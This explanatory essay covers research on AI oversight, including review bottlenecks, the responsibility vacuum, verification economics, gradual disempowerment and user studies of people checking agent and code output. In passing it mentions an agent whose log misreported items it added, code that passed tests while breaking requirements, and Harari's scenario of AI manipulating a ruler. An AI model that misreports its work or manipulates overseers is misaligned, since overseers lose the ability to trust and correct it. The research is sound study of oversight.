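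The market price of wheat condenses what thousands of farmers, millers and bakers know into a single number. A government form similarly reduces a household to an income band and a number of dependants. Losing this detail makes it possible for strangers to coordinate. A language model also condenses information, in this case an enormous body of human writing, which users can draw on by asking questions. On this view, the useful questions are who gains from the new arrangement, who loses, and which institutions could guard against deception, as auditors and regulators try to do in markets.

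This account explains the source of a model's abilities better than talk of alien minds does. It also makes the history of earlier technologies more useful, since people have had centuries of practice at governing markets and offices. But classing AI with markets does not mean that a person is involved at any particular step. In parts of financial markets, programs already trade against each other for long stretches, so someone could accept everything in the *Science* paper and still worry about Harari's chain of computers.

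Evans has since moved some way towards Harari's language. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Desikan and Evans (2026) repeat that AI is a cultural and social technology and not a humanlike mind. But they also call it "partly alien" and describe a model as both an instrument for reading a culture and "a new actor rewriting it". They acknowledge a mild tension between using models to measure culture and treating the models' arrival as an event that changes it.

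The practical difficulty is measurement. Researchers can use a language model to estimate what a population thinks, but if the same kind of model also writes much of what that population reads, the estimate goes out of date partly because these models change what people think. Guilbeault and colleagues compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The comparison is loose, and a pollster whose published polls sway voters would be a closer one.

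### Testing the comparison with print

People who call AI "the new printing press" may mean that it spreads material more widely, undermines established authorities, or speeds up cultural change. Qadri and colleagues object that each of these meanings implies a different lesson and a different policy. In a framework presented at a 2026 workshop, they ask anyone making such an analogy to specify the site (the part of human practice where the technology acts), the logic (the principle by which it organises its material), and the mechanism that carries out that logic. The site matters because one technology can have very different effects in different areas of practice. The telegraph shortened the delay between an event and its report in the news, but it also helped create modern speculation in commodity markets.

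The argument compares AI with older technologies in two uses, finding information and summarising a field. An index points a reader to a document, while a language model generates a likely answer from patterns across its training text, so there may be no single document to read. Encyclopaedias rely on editors and named contributors to summarise a field. People could attack Diderot's decisions about what to put in his *Encyclopédie* because they could see that he had made them. A language model tends to repeat what is common in its training text, as adjusted by later training, and a reader cannot see which views were rare or filtered out.

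By this test, the printing press is a poor match for a language model at both sites, because a press reproduces its source while a model blends many sources. The two are more alike in their effect on volume, since both made additional text very cheap to produce.

Qadri and colleagues conclude that the loss of a traceable source follows from how the models generate text, and that adding citations afterwards cannot repair it. They concede that a system that retrieves documents and then writes from them loses only some of this traceability. When the boil-water story links to the company's notice, a reader can compare the two, however the model produced its sentences. The reader has much less to check against when a model answers from its training alone. The paper is a conceptual argument without measurements, and Qadri and colleagues grant that people can dispute which effects are built in.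 Opacity, for instance, may be partly due to how little developers have spent on making models easier to inspect.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) raises a similar worry about the people who use these systems. Hila distinguishes believing something because one understands the reasons for it from believing it because the source is usually right. Language models can support the second kind of belief but not the first. Hila argues that the danger grows as the models become more accurate, since people have less cause to work out the reasons themselves when the answers are nearly always correct. An editor who relied on such a model would slip into nominal review even if no one had made a mistake. Hila's argument is philosophical, so whether people actually behave this way still has to be tested empirically.

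### Variation, transmission and selection

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2023) explains changes in ideas the way biologists explain evolution, without supposing that anything intended the result. Culture changes when people produce variants, pass them on, and keep some while dropping others. Machines now take part in all three processes. Generative models produce variants, chatbots and recommendation programs pass them on, and ranking programs affect which ones survive. In Go, for example, a machine produced an unfamiliar move, people studied it, and according to Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology who appeared with Harari in 2024, it changed how people play the game.

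Human players still chose which of the machine's moves to keep, and a losing move would have given itself away. In an automated publishing pipeline, software may do the selecting too, by a measure unrelated to truth. Suppose that a site's software tests headlines and gives each kind more space according to the clicks it gets. Exaggerated headlines start as 1 in 100 and draw 10 per cent more clicks than accurate ones, so their ratio to accurate headlines grows by 10 per cent each round:

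ratio after n rounds = (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

After one round, the share of exaggerated headlines rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. It reaches 54 per cent after 50 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 100, though no program in this example has a view about exaggeration. An editor reviewing any one round would see almost no change from the round before, so the editor has to check the selection rule as well as the headlines.

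Citing internal Facebook documents released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Raskin says that removing the reshare button after a post had passed through two people would have reduced misinformation and hate speech more than the tens of billions of dollars the company was spending on moderation. He says Facebook declined because the change slightly reduced engagement. This is a campaigner's account of leaked documents, and the comparison with moderation spending is hard to verify. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a limit on resharing applies to every post without a moderator having to review each one.

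People also adjust what they write to suit the program that selects it. Raskin reports that political parties in Europe, India and Taiwan complained to Facebook after it changed its ranking to favour posts that drew comments. Their policy papers had once attracted some engagement and now attracted none, so they posted angrier material. People wrote and presumably approved those posts, but the ranking program still influenced the content.

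### Institutions that need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that large institutions serve human interests as well as they do partly because people control them through votes, laws and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so each has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems supply more of the labour, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system seeks power, with losses in one area making it harder to resist losses in another.

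A newspaper publisher who wants to bury a story about an advertiser may have to contend with reporters who can refuse, resign or tell a rival. They check the publisher's power even if no rule gives them a veto, because the paper cannot come out without them. Once software can produce the paper, the publisher can ignore them. Keeping one editor to approve each article would keep a human in the loop but restore little of the bargaining power the reporters had, because one editor is easy to replace.

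The word "partly" is important to this argument, because many countries pay pensions to people who no longer work and protect children who have never worked or voted. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners vote, and that the workers whom institutions do need care about their parents and children. It is hard to separate the effect of dependence on people from the effects of law and affection, because no modern state has been able to manage without most of its population. States that live on oil revenue are the nearest comparison. Many of them do answer less to their citizens, but Norway is rich in oil and remains a democracy. It was already a democracy with working institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that it matters whether those institutions or the oil came first.

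Harari's account of dictatorship raises a different fear: a ruler who puts AI at the centre of the state gets a powerful subordinate that may learn to manipulate him, and the system loses the courts and free press that might have corrected its mistakes. This scenario requires AI systems capable of strategy, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe requires only systems that are cheaper than people and owners who choose them for that reason.

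### The pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change their habits, rules and divisions of work. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

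Harari agrees with some of this. He compares complaints that ChatGPT had changed little in two years to a conversation about railways in London in 1832, two years after the first commercial railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester. Railways went on to transform economies and families, but this took decades. He also says that people most need time to adapt to the AI revolution. But while Kapoor and colleagues think slow institutions will slow AI's effects, Harari fears that AI will act at its own speed while institutions are still catching up.

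Each is probably right about different steps and different organisations. A hospital cannot let software issue diagnoses until its doctors, lawyers and insurers have agreed, and their reluctance slows adoption. Editors, contracts and a reputation to protect slow an established newspaper in much the same way. Someone starting a news site has none of these constraints. One person with a model and a publishing account can put out hundreds of articles a day without any existing institution changing its habits, and those institutions then have to deal with the articles. Readers may ignore the new site and search engines may refuse to list it, but only after the articles are published.

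## Formal models of output that outruns review

A site that publishes hundreds of articles a day can still require an editor to approve each one, but the approval means less as the articles come faster. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe this problem with two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and H is the number that the person approving them can review in that time. They write about code produced by AI agents, where a person must sign off each change before it takes effect, but the same comparison works for articles or patent applications. How well a formal model like this describes a real newsroom depends on whether its assumptions hold there.

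### Approval without understanding

When G is no larger than H, a reviewer has time to open each change, understand what it does and take responsibility for it. As G grows, each decision gets less time. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds H by some factor τ (tau), the time per decision drops below the minimum a person needs to understand the change. Reviewers keep approving changes, but they rely on substitutes for understanding, such as passing automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review", another name for nominal review.

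The result is a responsibility vacuum: a decision takes effect while nobody has both the authority and the capacity to answer for it. Authority is the formal right to make the decision. Capacity is the ability, in the time available, to work out what the decision rests on and how it could fail. For a decision D and any person or body E,

vacuum(D) = D occurred, and no E had both authority(E, D) and capacity(E, D).

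Suppose a faulty change gets through and investigators ask why. The reviewer approved it because the tests had passed, and the test system had relied on a report from the agent that wrote the code. Romanchuk and Bondar illustrate this with a schematic program that only checks whether the agent's output contains the words "tests: pass". Everyone followed the procedure, and the log shows the same approval whether or not the reviewer read the change.

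Suppose an editor can check 48 articles in an eight-hour day, spending ten minutes on each, and nobody can understand an article in under three minutes. An editor who divides the day evenly understands every article up to 160 a day and none beyond that, so the threshold τ is 160/48, or about 3.3. If the editor instead read 48 articles properly and approved the rest without checking them, someone could still answer for those 48 at any volume. The sudden collapse therefore depends on how people divide their attention as well as on G and H. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that a threshold exists and do not measure one, since they think the argument does not depend on its value. They limit the claim to decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse, in organisations that require a separate sign-off for each.

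Their most surprising claim is that more automated checks can make the vacuum worse. A green tick takes less time to read than the code does, so a reviewer who gets more ticks but no more hours will spend less time on the code. Over the years reviewers may stop opening the code, and H falls. This is plausible, but Romanchuk and Bondar assume the behaviour instead of demonstrating it. The checks also stop some faulty changes before anyone sees them. An extra check could therefore reduce both the number of errors and the number of decisions that anyone understands.

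Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways out of the responsibility vacuum: an organisation can slow its output to a rate people can verify, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system instead of each decision, or let the system act by itself and accept liability as an organisation. They think most organisations end up in the vacuum by default because they can then avoid choosing.

### 480 articles and one editor

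Simple arithmetic gives the number of errors that reach readers. Suppose a system writes 480 articles a day and 5 per cent of them, or 24, contain a serious error. One editor can check 48 articles a day and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them. The publisher releases the other 432 without review. These figures are invented, and catch rates vary widely in experiments on human reviewers and AI judges.

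The editor could pick 48 articles at random, or an AI judge could read all 480 and send the editor only those it flags. Suppose the judge flags 80 per cent of the articles with errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 456 sound ones. If it shares blind spots with the model that wrote the articles, it may flag only 40 per cent of those with errors.

| Step | Random checking | AI judge flags 80% of errors | AI judge flags 40% of errors |
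|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach the editor | 24 × 48/480 = 2.4 | 24 × 0.8 = 19.2 | 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 |
| Sound articles that reach the editor | 45.6 | 456 × 0.05 = 22.8 | 456 × 0.05 = 22.8 |
| Articles the editor reads | 48 | 42 | 32.4 |
| Errors the editor catches | 2.4 × 0.8 = 1.9 | 19.2 × 0.8 = 15.4 | 9.6 × 0.8 = 7.7 |
| Errors published | about 22 | about 9 | about 16 |

Even the poor AI judge is better than random checking, but the editor can't easily tell it from the good one. When the AI judge misses more errors, it flags fewer articles, so the editor's pile shrinks from 42 to 32 while the number of published errors nearly doubles. To the editor, the smaller pile would look like a sign that the articles had improved.

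The arrangement is also limited by how many articles the editor can read. If the system writes 960 articles a day, the good AI judge flags 84, and the editor can read only 48 of them. If the publisher releases the other 36 unread, it publishes about 30 errors a day. Output has doubled, but published errors have more than tripled, because the editor can no longer read every flagged article.

### Errors that build up along a chain

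An article written by agents may itself take many steps, and each is a chance to go wrong. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to produce a story about a boil-water notice, from finding the notice to drawing the boundary for the phone alert, and gets each step right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67.

A third of the stories contain at least one mistake, though anyone inspecting a single step would find it very reliable. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) reports that a longer chain of 100 steps succeeds 36.6 per cent of the time if each step is right 99 per cent of the time, and 0.6 per cent of the time if each is right 95 per cent of the time.

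A person can limit the risk by checking the work at intervals. If each step succeeds with probability p, keeping the chance of success between checks above R requires a check at least every log R/log p steps, rounded down. For R of 80 per cent and p of 98 per cent, that means every 11 steps. A task twice as long needs about twice as many checks, so Liang concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the length of the task, and that better agents only reduce the effort per step.

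Liang admits that this conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a fixed share of decisions needs a person. With an 80 per cent target, the same formula gives an interval between checks of 2 steps at 90 per cent reliability, 22 at 99 per cent and 223 at 99.9 per cent. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the interval about ten times longer. Human checking could therefore shrink if agents become reliable faster than people give them longer tasks, which is a more hopeful result than Liang draws from the formula.

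Real errors are rarely independent. If an agent starts from the wrong notice, many later steps fail together, so the mistakes are concentrated in fewer stories and more stories are entirely correct. In the extreme case, all 20 steps fail on the same stories and 98 per cent of stories are entirely correct. Clustering does harm when one of the steps is a check, because the checker then fails on the same stories as the writer. A checker with different weaknesses helps a good deal. If later steps catch half of all mistakes, each step is in effect right 99 per cent of the time, and the share of correct stories rises from 67 to 82 per cent.

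### Faster drafts and longer queues

Speeding up the writing does less for the whole job than people tend to expect. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, illustrates this with a formula known in computing as Amdahl's law. If writing takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

If writing takes a fifth of a job's time and becomes 20 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even if writing were instant, the job would be only 1.25 times faster. The calculation assumes that each step must finish before the next begins, and teams can do better by overlapping the steps.

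Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that a queue can get longer even when the average job takes less human time. In their main example, a person does a job by hand in about an hour, with little variation. Reviewing an AI draft instead takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes an average of about 2 hours 20 minutes to repair. The average human time per job falls to 51 minutes, but each long repair delays every job behind it.

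For one team working at a steady pace, the average wait before a job starts is

wait = λq/(2(1 − λm)),

where λ is the number of jobs arriving per hour, m is the average time per job in hours, and q is the average of the squared times, which long jobs push up sharply. In the example, q is 1.1 by hand and about 1.63 with AI. When a job arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. When 0.9 jobs arrive each hour, it is about five hours by hand and a little over three with AI. The two methods break even at 0.76 jobs an hour, so in this example AI helps only a team that is already under heavy pressure.

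Using AI may also let an overloaded team keep up, provided that review and expected repairs take less human time than doing the job by hand. If 1.1 jobs arrive each hour, the team keeps falling behind unless at least 61 per cent of them go through the AI route. At 1.2 jobs an hour, it falls behind even if all of them do, because 1.2 jobs at 0.85 hours each require 1.02 hours of work for every hour available.

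In the same paper, Bartolucci and Vivo offer a reason why checking gets worse under pressure even when nobody is careless. Each minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays all the others, so a busy reviewer should skip any draft whose chance of error is below a certain level, and that level rises as the queue grows. In one illustrative calculation, making risky drafts more common raises the cut-off from an 11 per cent chance of error to 33 per cent, so the reviewer lets more doubtful drafts through unread when there are more of them. This suggests that telling overloaded reviewers to be more careful will achieve little, since they are already using their time sensibly.

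Oversight can also fail when reviewers are keeping up with their queue, because cases may still wait too long. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats cases that agents refer to human operators as a queue, and compares the wait with the time in which someone can still undo the action. Suppose an operator needs five minutes per case on average, and ten cases an hour arrive at random. The operator can handle 12 an hour, yet by the standard formula a case waits 25 minutes on average. That wait is acceptable for a correction to a recipe, but a false emergency alert will have reached every phone in the district long before then, which is the situation Wiener warned of in 1960. *SARC*'s remedies are to add operators, refer fewer cases, forbid the action outright, or have the system refuse by default when no operator answers in time.

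### The cost of automating and the cost of verifying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined level at which AI can do most intellectual work that people do. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty/(computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known/expert's experience

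Doubling both computing power and recorded knowledge cuts the cost to automate to a quarter. The cost to verify changes much more slowly, because people take years to gain experience and some outcomes take years to appear. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait a decade. A news editor can check a football score in seconds, but an allegation that a minister took a bribe may stay in dispute for years. More experienced experts work faster but charge more, so verification becomes more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

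A firm will automate a task when automation costs less than a person's wage, and will verify the result when verification costs less than its budget for checking. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that meet both conditions the "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in the "runaway risk zone". A firm may well deploy AI there anyway, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

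The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents can affordably do 70, people can affordably verify 50, and 40 are in both groups. The gap is 20, but agents can do 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from this larger set of tasks.

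Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen for two further reasons. First, junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating their jobs reduces the supply of future experts. In the simplest version of the model, long-run experience equals hours of practice divided by the rate at which skill fades. Halving practice therefore halves experience and, at an unchanged wage, doubles the cost to verify. Second, when experts correct a machine's work, their corrections become training data that makes their field easier to automate. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their account but does not show that anyone has become worse at checking.

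Most of the proposed remedies lower the cost to verify or raise the budget for it. Strict liability and compulsory insurance would make firms pay for the harm their systems cause, giving them a reason to spend more on checking. Better monitoring tools would condense an agent's activity into a form experts can review quickly, and signed records would show which model and sources produced an item. Simulated practice could replace some of the experience that juniors no longer get at work. Catalini and colleagues also want systems that become more cautious when oversight is weak, and public funding for shared tests and records of past failures.

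They also propose a ceiling on output. A firm would decide how much risk it accepts and deploy only as many agents as that limit allows, given how well aligned the agents are with its intentions and what share of their work it can verify. Raising that share from 60 to 80 per cent would halve the share it cannot verify, allowing the firm to deploy twice as many agents.

None of these quantities comes from data, and the single number for "alignment" combines many different things. The gap widens in the model because computing power is assumed to keep growing while experience declines and outcomes still take a long time to learn. The remedies work by changing those conditions, so the model is better read as a list of what a society would have to change than as a forecast.

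### Limiting what enters review

Catalini and colleagues mainly want checking to grow along with output. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, doubts that it can keep up in places such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit work, mistakes can do serious harm, a person must answer for the decision, and no program can settle whether the work is correct. There, Naito argues, review stays real only while

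V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of submissions, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. An office with 100 hours a week can give 50 submissions two hours each. If AI helps applicants write longer submissions that need four hours, the office can review only 25 properly, even if the number of applicants has not changed.

The argument depends on growth rates. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95 per cent postpones it by 11.4 years. With a fixed staff, halving the growth rate to 15 per cent nearly doubles the time before overload. If an office adds the same number of reviewers each year, a load that grows at a compound rate will eventually exceed their capacity, though this may take a long time if the office starts with plenty of spare capacity.

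Naito therefore proposes to limit what enters review without judging its content. An AI system that judged content could be wrong, and people who judged it would use up the time the limit is meant to save. The design has these parts:

- a limit on the number of submissions from each verified person
- a score for the likely workload, based on things a clerk can count, such as pages, patent claims and references
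- a cap on the total hours that reviewers work in each period
- a cost, paid in a verified person's time, for submissions that exceed the limits

To show that the last part is possible, Naito describes an office where applicants must wait in person, for 16 hours if the submission is very heavy. Naito does not recommend this, because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away, while rich applicants could pay others to wait.

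Naito tested the design in 100,000 simulated cases with assumed ranges for each quantity. Reviewers became overloaded after a median of five years with hiring and better tools alone, and eight years with the full design. The typical gain within a single case was also three years. The advantage disappeared in most cases if applicants learned to evade the workload score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might do so in one or two. Even with the full design, half of the demand exceeded reviewers' capacity by the tenth year. The limit on submissions per person did better, keeping the load within capacity for the full 30 years of the simulation if the work per submission did not grow.

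The proposal suits an institution that cannot control how much other people send it. The preprint server arXiv, for example, limited each submitter to two submissions a month in 2026. A publisher that runs its own writing system can simply write less, without a workload score, if it is willing to publish fewer articles than its competitors.

### Oversight saturation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes what the overload might look like inside an organisation. It uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and in greater numbers than their human overseers can follow. Reviewers come to trust the output too readily, grow tired of repeated approval requests, and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. This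 can go on for a long time before a visible failure.

Reid and colleagues use no equations, but their account suggests how an organisation could measure the quantities that the formal models assume. They recommend slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The organisation can also have reviewers judge a sample of past cases with as much time as they need, and compare the results with what they catch at normal speed. Repeating this at several workloads would show whether understanding collapses at a threshold, as Romanchuk and Bondar suppose, or declines gradually.

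Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Automatic rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, while people review unusual or irreversible ones. Reviewers need the power to stop an agent and undo its work, and people should make some decisions entirely themselves to keep their skills. Like Naito's cap, the maximum load turns a shortage of reviewers into a delay, which managers will notice sooner than a fall in the quality of review.

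### Whether better tools raise review capacity

The main objection to these models is that better tools and AI checkers will raise review capacity too. The results for the 480 articles support this objection, since a good AI judge cut published errors from 22 to 9 without extra work for the editor. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) adds that everyone who checks a scientific paper has to repeat the work of checking it. If an author spends five hours laying out the evidence more clearly, and this saves each of 50 readers half an hour, the readers save 25 hours in total.

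Romanchuk and Bondar reply that better tools may move the threshold but cannot remove it, because for any fixed H some larger G exists. This is true, but it shows only that overload would occur at some volume. A given organisation may never reach that volume; a town, for example, has only so much news in a day. Naito's reply is better because it compares rates of growth. Naito concedes that reviewers never fall behind if capacity grows as fast as the load, but points out that the workforce of trained human reviewers would then have to grow as fast as AI output. More accurate AI may not help enough either. If applications triple while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

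Naito argues that a fallible AI checker must itself be checked, so the work eventually falls to a person with limited time. Catalini and colleagues add that AI checkers make verification appear to take little effort while sharing the blind spots of the systems they check. Liang makes an exception for work that a program can test conclusively, such as a mathematical proof, where human checking need not grow with the output. Naito's argument also excludes such work.

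A person can test an AI judge on a sample, so Naito's point about checking the checker is weaker than it looks. In the worked example, an editor would need a little over six working days to read 300 of the articles that the AI judge had not flagged. The editor would expect to find about three errors with the good AI judge and about eight with the poor one. If the site published ten times as much, the sample could stay about the same size, so the audit would not take longer. The editor would have to repeat it whenever the writing model or the AI judge changed, and it would not reveal errors that the editor also fails to recognise.

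With an audit like this, the editor can estimate how many of the unflagged articles are wrong, but can't identify which ones. The audit could support Romanchuk and Bondar's option of making someone responsible for a whole batch, though that person would have to accept in advance that some of the articles will be false.

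## Experiments on people who check AI output

The example of 480 articles assumed an 80 per cent catch rate for the editor, which looks high compared with the results of recent experiments. In four studies from 2026, people caught between 39 and 76 per cent of the faults the researchers knew about.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Plant operators and pilots supervised machines decades before editors did. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that a designer who automates a plant because people are unreliable still leaves people the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator watches the system and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something unusual has already happened.

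Operators get less practice once a process is automated. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while novices made it swing above and below the target. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. Knowledge also fades without use, and people only acquire it properly by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that supervisors at the time were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never have learned.

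Vigilance experiments published in 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an alert operator may struggle to judge whether an automatic system's decisions are right, because the company installed the system to make better decisions than the operator does.

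Bainbridge drew on other people's research in industry, and the argument applies only partly to editors. An editor can usually take time to reread an article, while the operator of a failing reactor has to act quickly. The point about practice applies more directly, because an editor who no longer reports or drafts has fewer chances to learn how stories go wrong. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or training them on simulators. The most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

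### People, AI and the two combined

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. It found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gap between the pair and the better partner was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23), where a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. If the better partner alone averaged 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, the pair would average about 67.7.

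The human-AI pair gained where people were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better. One plausible reason is that a person who knows more than the AI can tell when to overrule it, while a person who knows less overrules it at the wrong moments. The pair also lost ground on decision tasks but did significantly better on content-creation tasks. Approving or rejecting a draft is a decision, so both results are discouraging for a newsroom whose AI already checks facts better than its editor.

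Most of those experiments used older systems that classified or predicted things. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, though only 171 of the results allow this second comparison. The margins of error in the 2024 and 2026 analyses overlap, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown. Pairs did better when they divided the work into separate sub-tasks, but the studies differed in many other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments.

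AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, which provides the largest body of evidence on people working with AI. The agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the promising ones and extracted the figures. The researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different family of models checked a further sample. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors.

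Both analyses measure average performance, which can give a misspelt name the same weight as a libel. A publisher may keep an editor mainly to stop libels, and an average across hundreds of laboratory tasks gives little information about how often editors do so.

### Overseeing a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent shows the user its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

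In the first study, participants had an agent do three tasks at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list a recipe site's tuna appetisers in a file, and calculate what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, among the attempts that finished, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten appetiser lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

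The errors were small and easy to miss. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three added items when the agent had added two, and the participant believed the log. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

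The second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written summary with links to the supporting screenshots, and a list of the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the summary and 65 per cent with the list. They took nearly nine minutes a task with the list and six and a half with the other displays. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

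Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible series of steps but misread a page at one of them, and a flowchart of the steps will not show the error.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list to the full log and linked each requirement to highlighted text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They saw four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new display, and had about five minutes for each answer.

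The new display helped participants catch errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Their accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, only two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right ones. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

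A possible reason is that the display put a green tick beside each requirement met according to the agent's own log, so any error in the log could produce a wrong tick. The display made the agent's account quicker to read but did not test it. Participants also tended to check the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete, a gap like the missing number of homes in the boil-water story.

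With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Participants could also open a browser and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays.

### Silent errors in code and news

Programmers can run automatic tests, which editors mostly can't, but they still miss many defects. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

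Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

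Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when the same AI writes the code and the tests, the tests no longer count as independent evidence, and the user has to check both. AI reviews can also misdirect the attention of people checking code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written code reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

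In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements and could not tell machine-written texts from human ones. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items, after which fatigue set in. The average participant made about two judgements, so the pattern over long runs comes from a small minority. Recognising a machine's style is also a different skill from recognising a false statement, and an editor in an AI pipeline already knows where the draft came from.

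### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can affect even a rested expert on the first item of the day. According to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), operators check a system less as it becomes more reliable. Some of this reduction is sensible, since checking a machine that is nearly always right rarely finds an error.

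Dissanayake and colleagues saw that trust in an agent can return after a single correct task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, so the size of the drop is unreliable.

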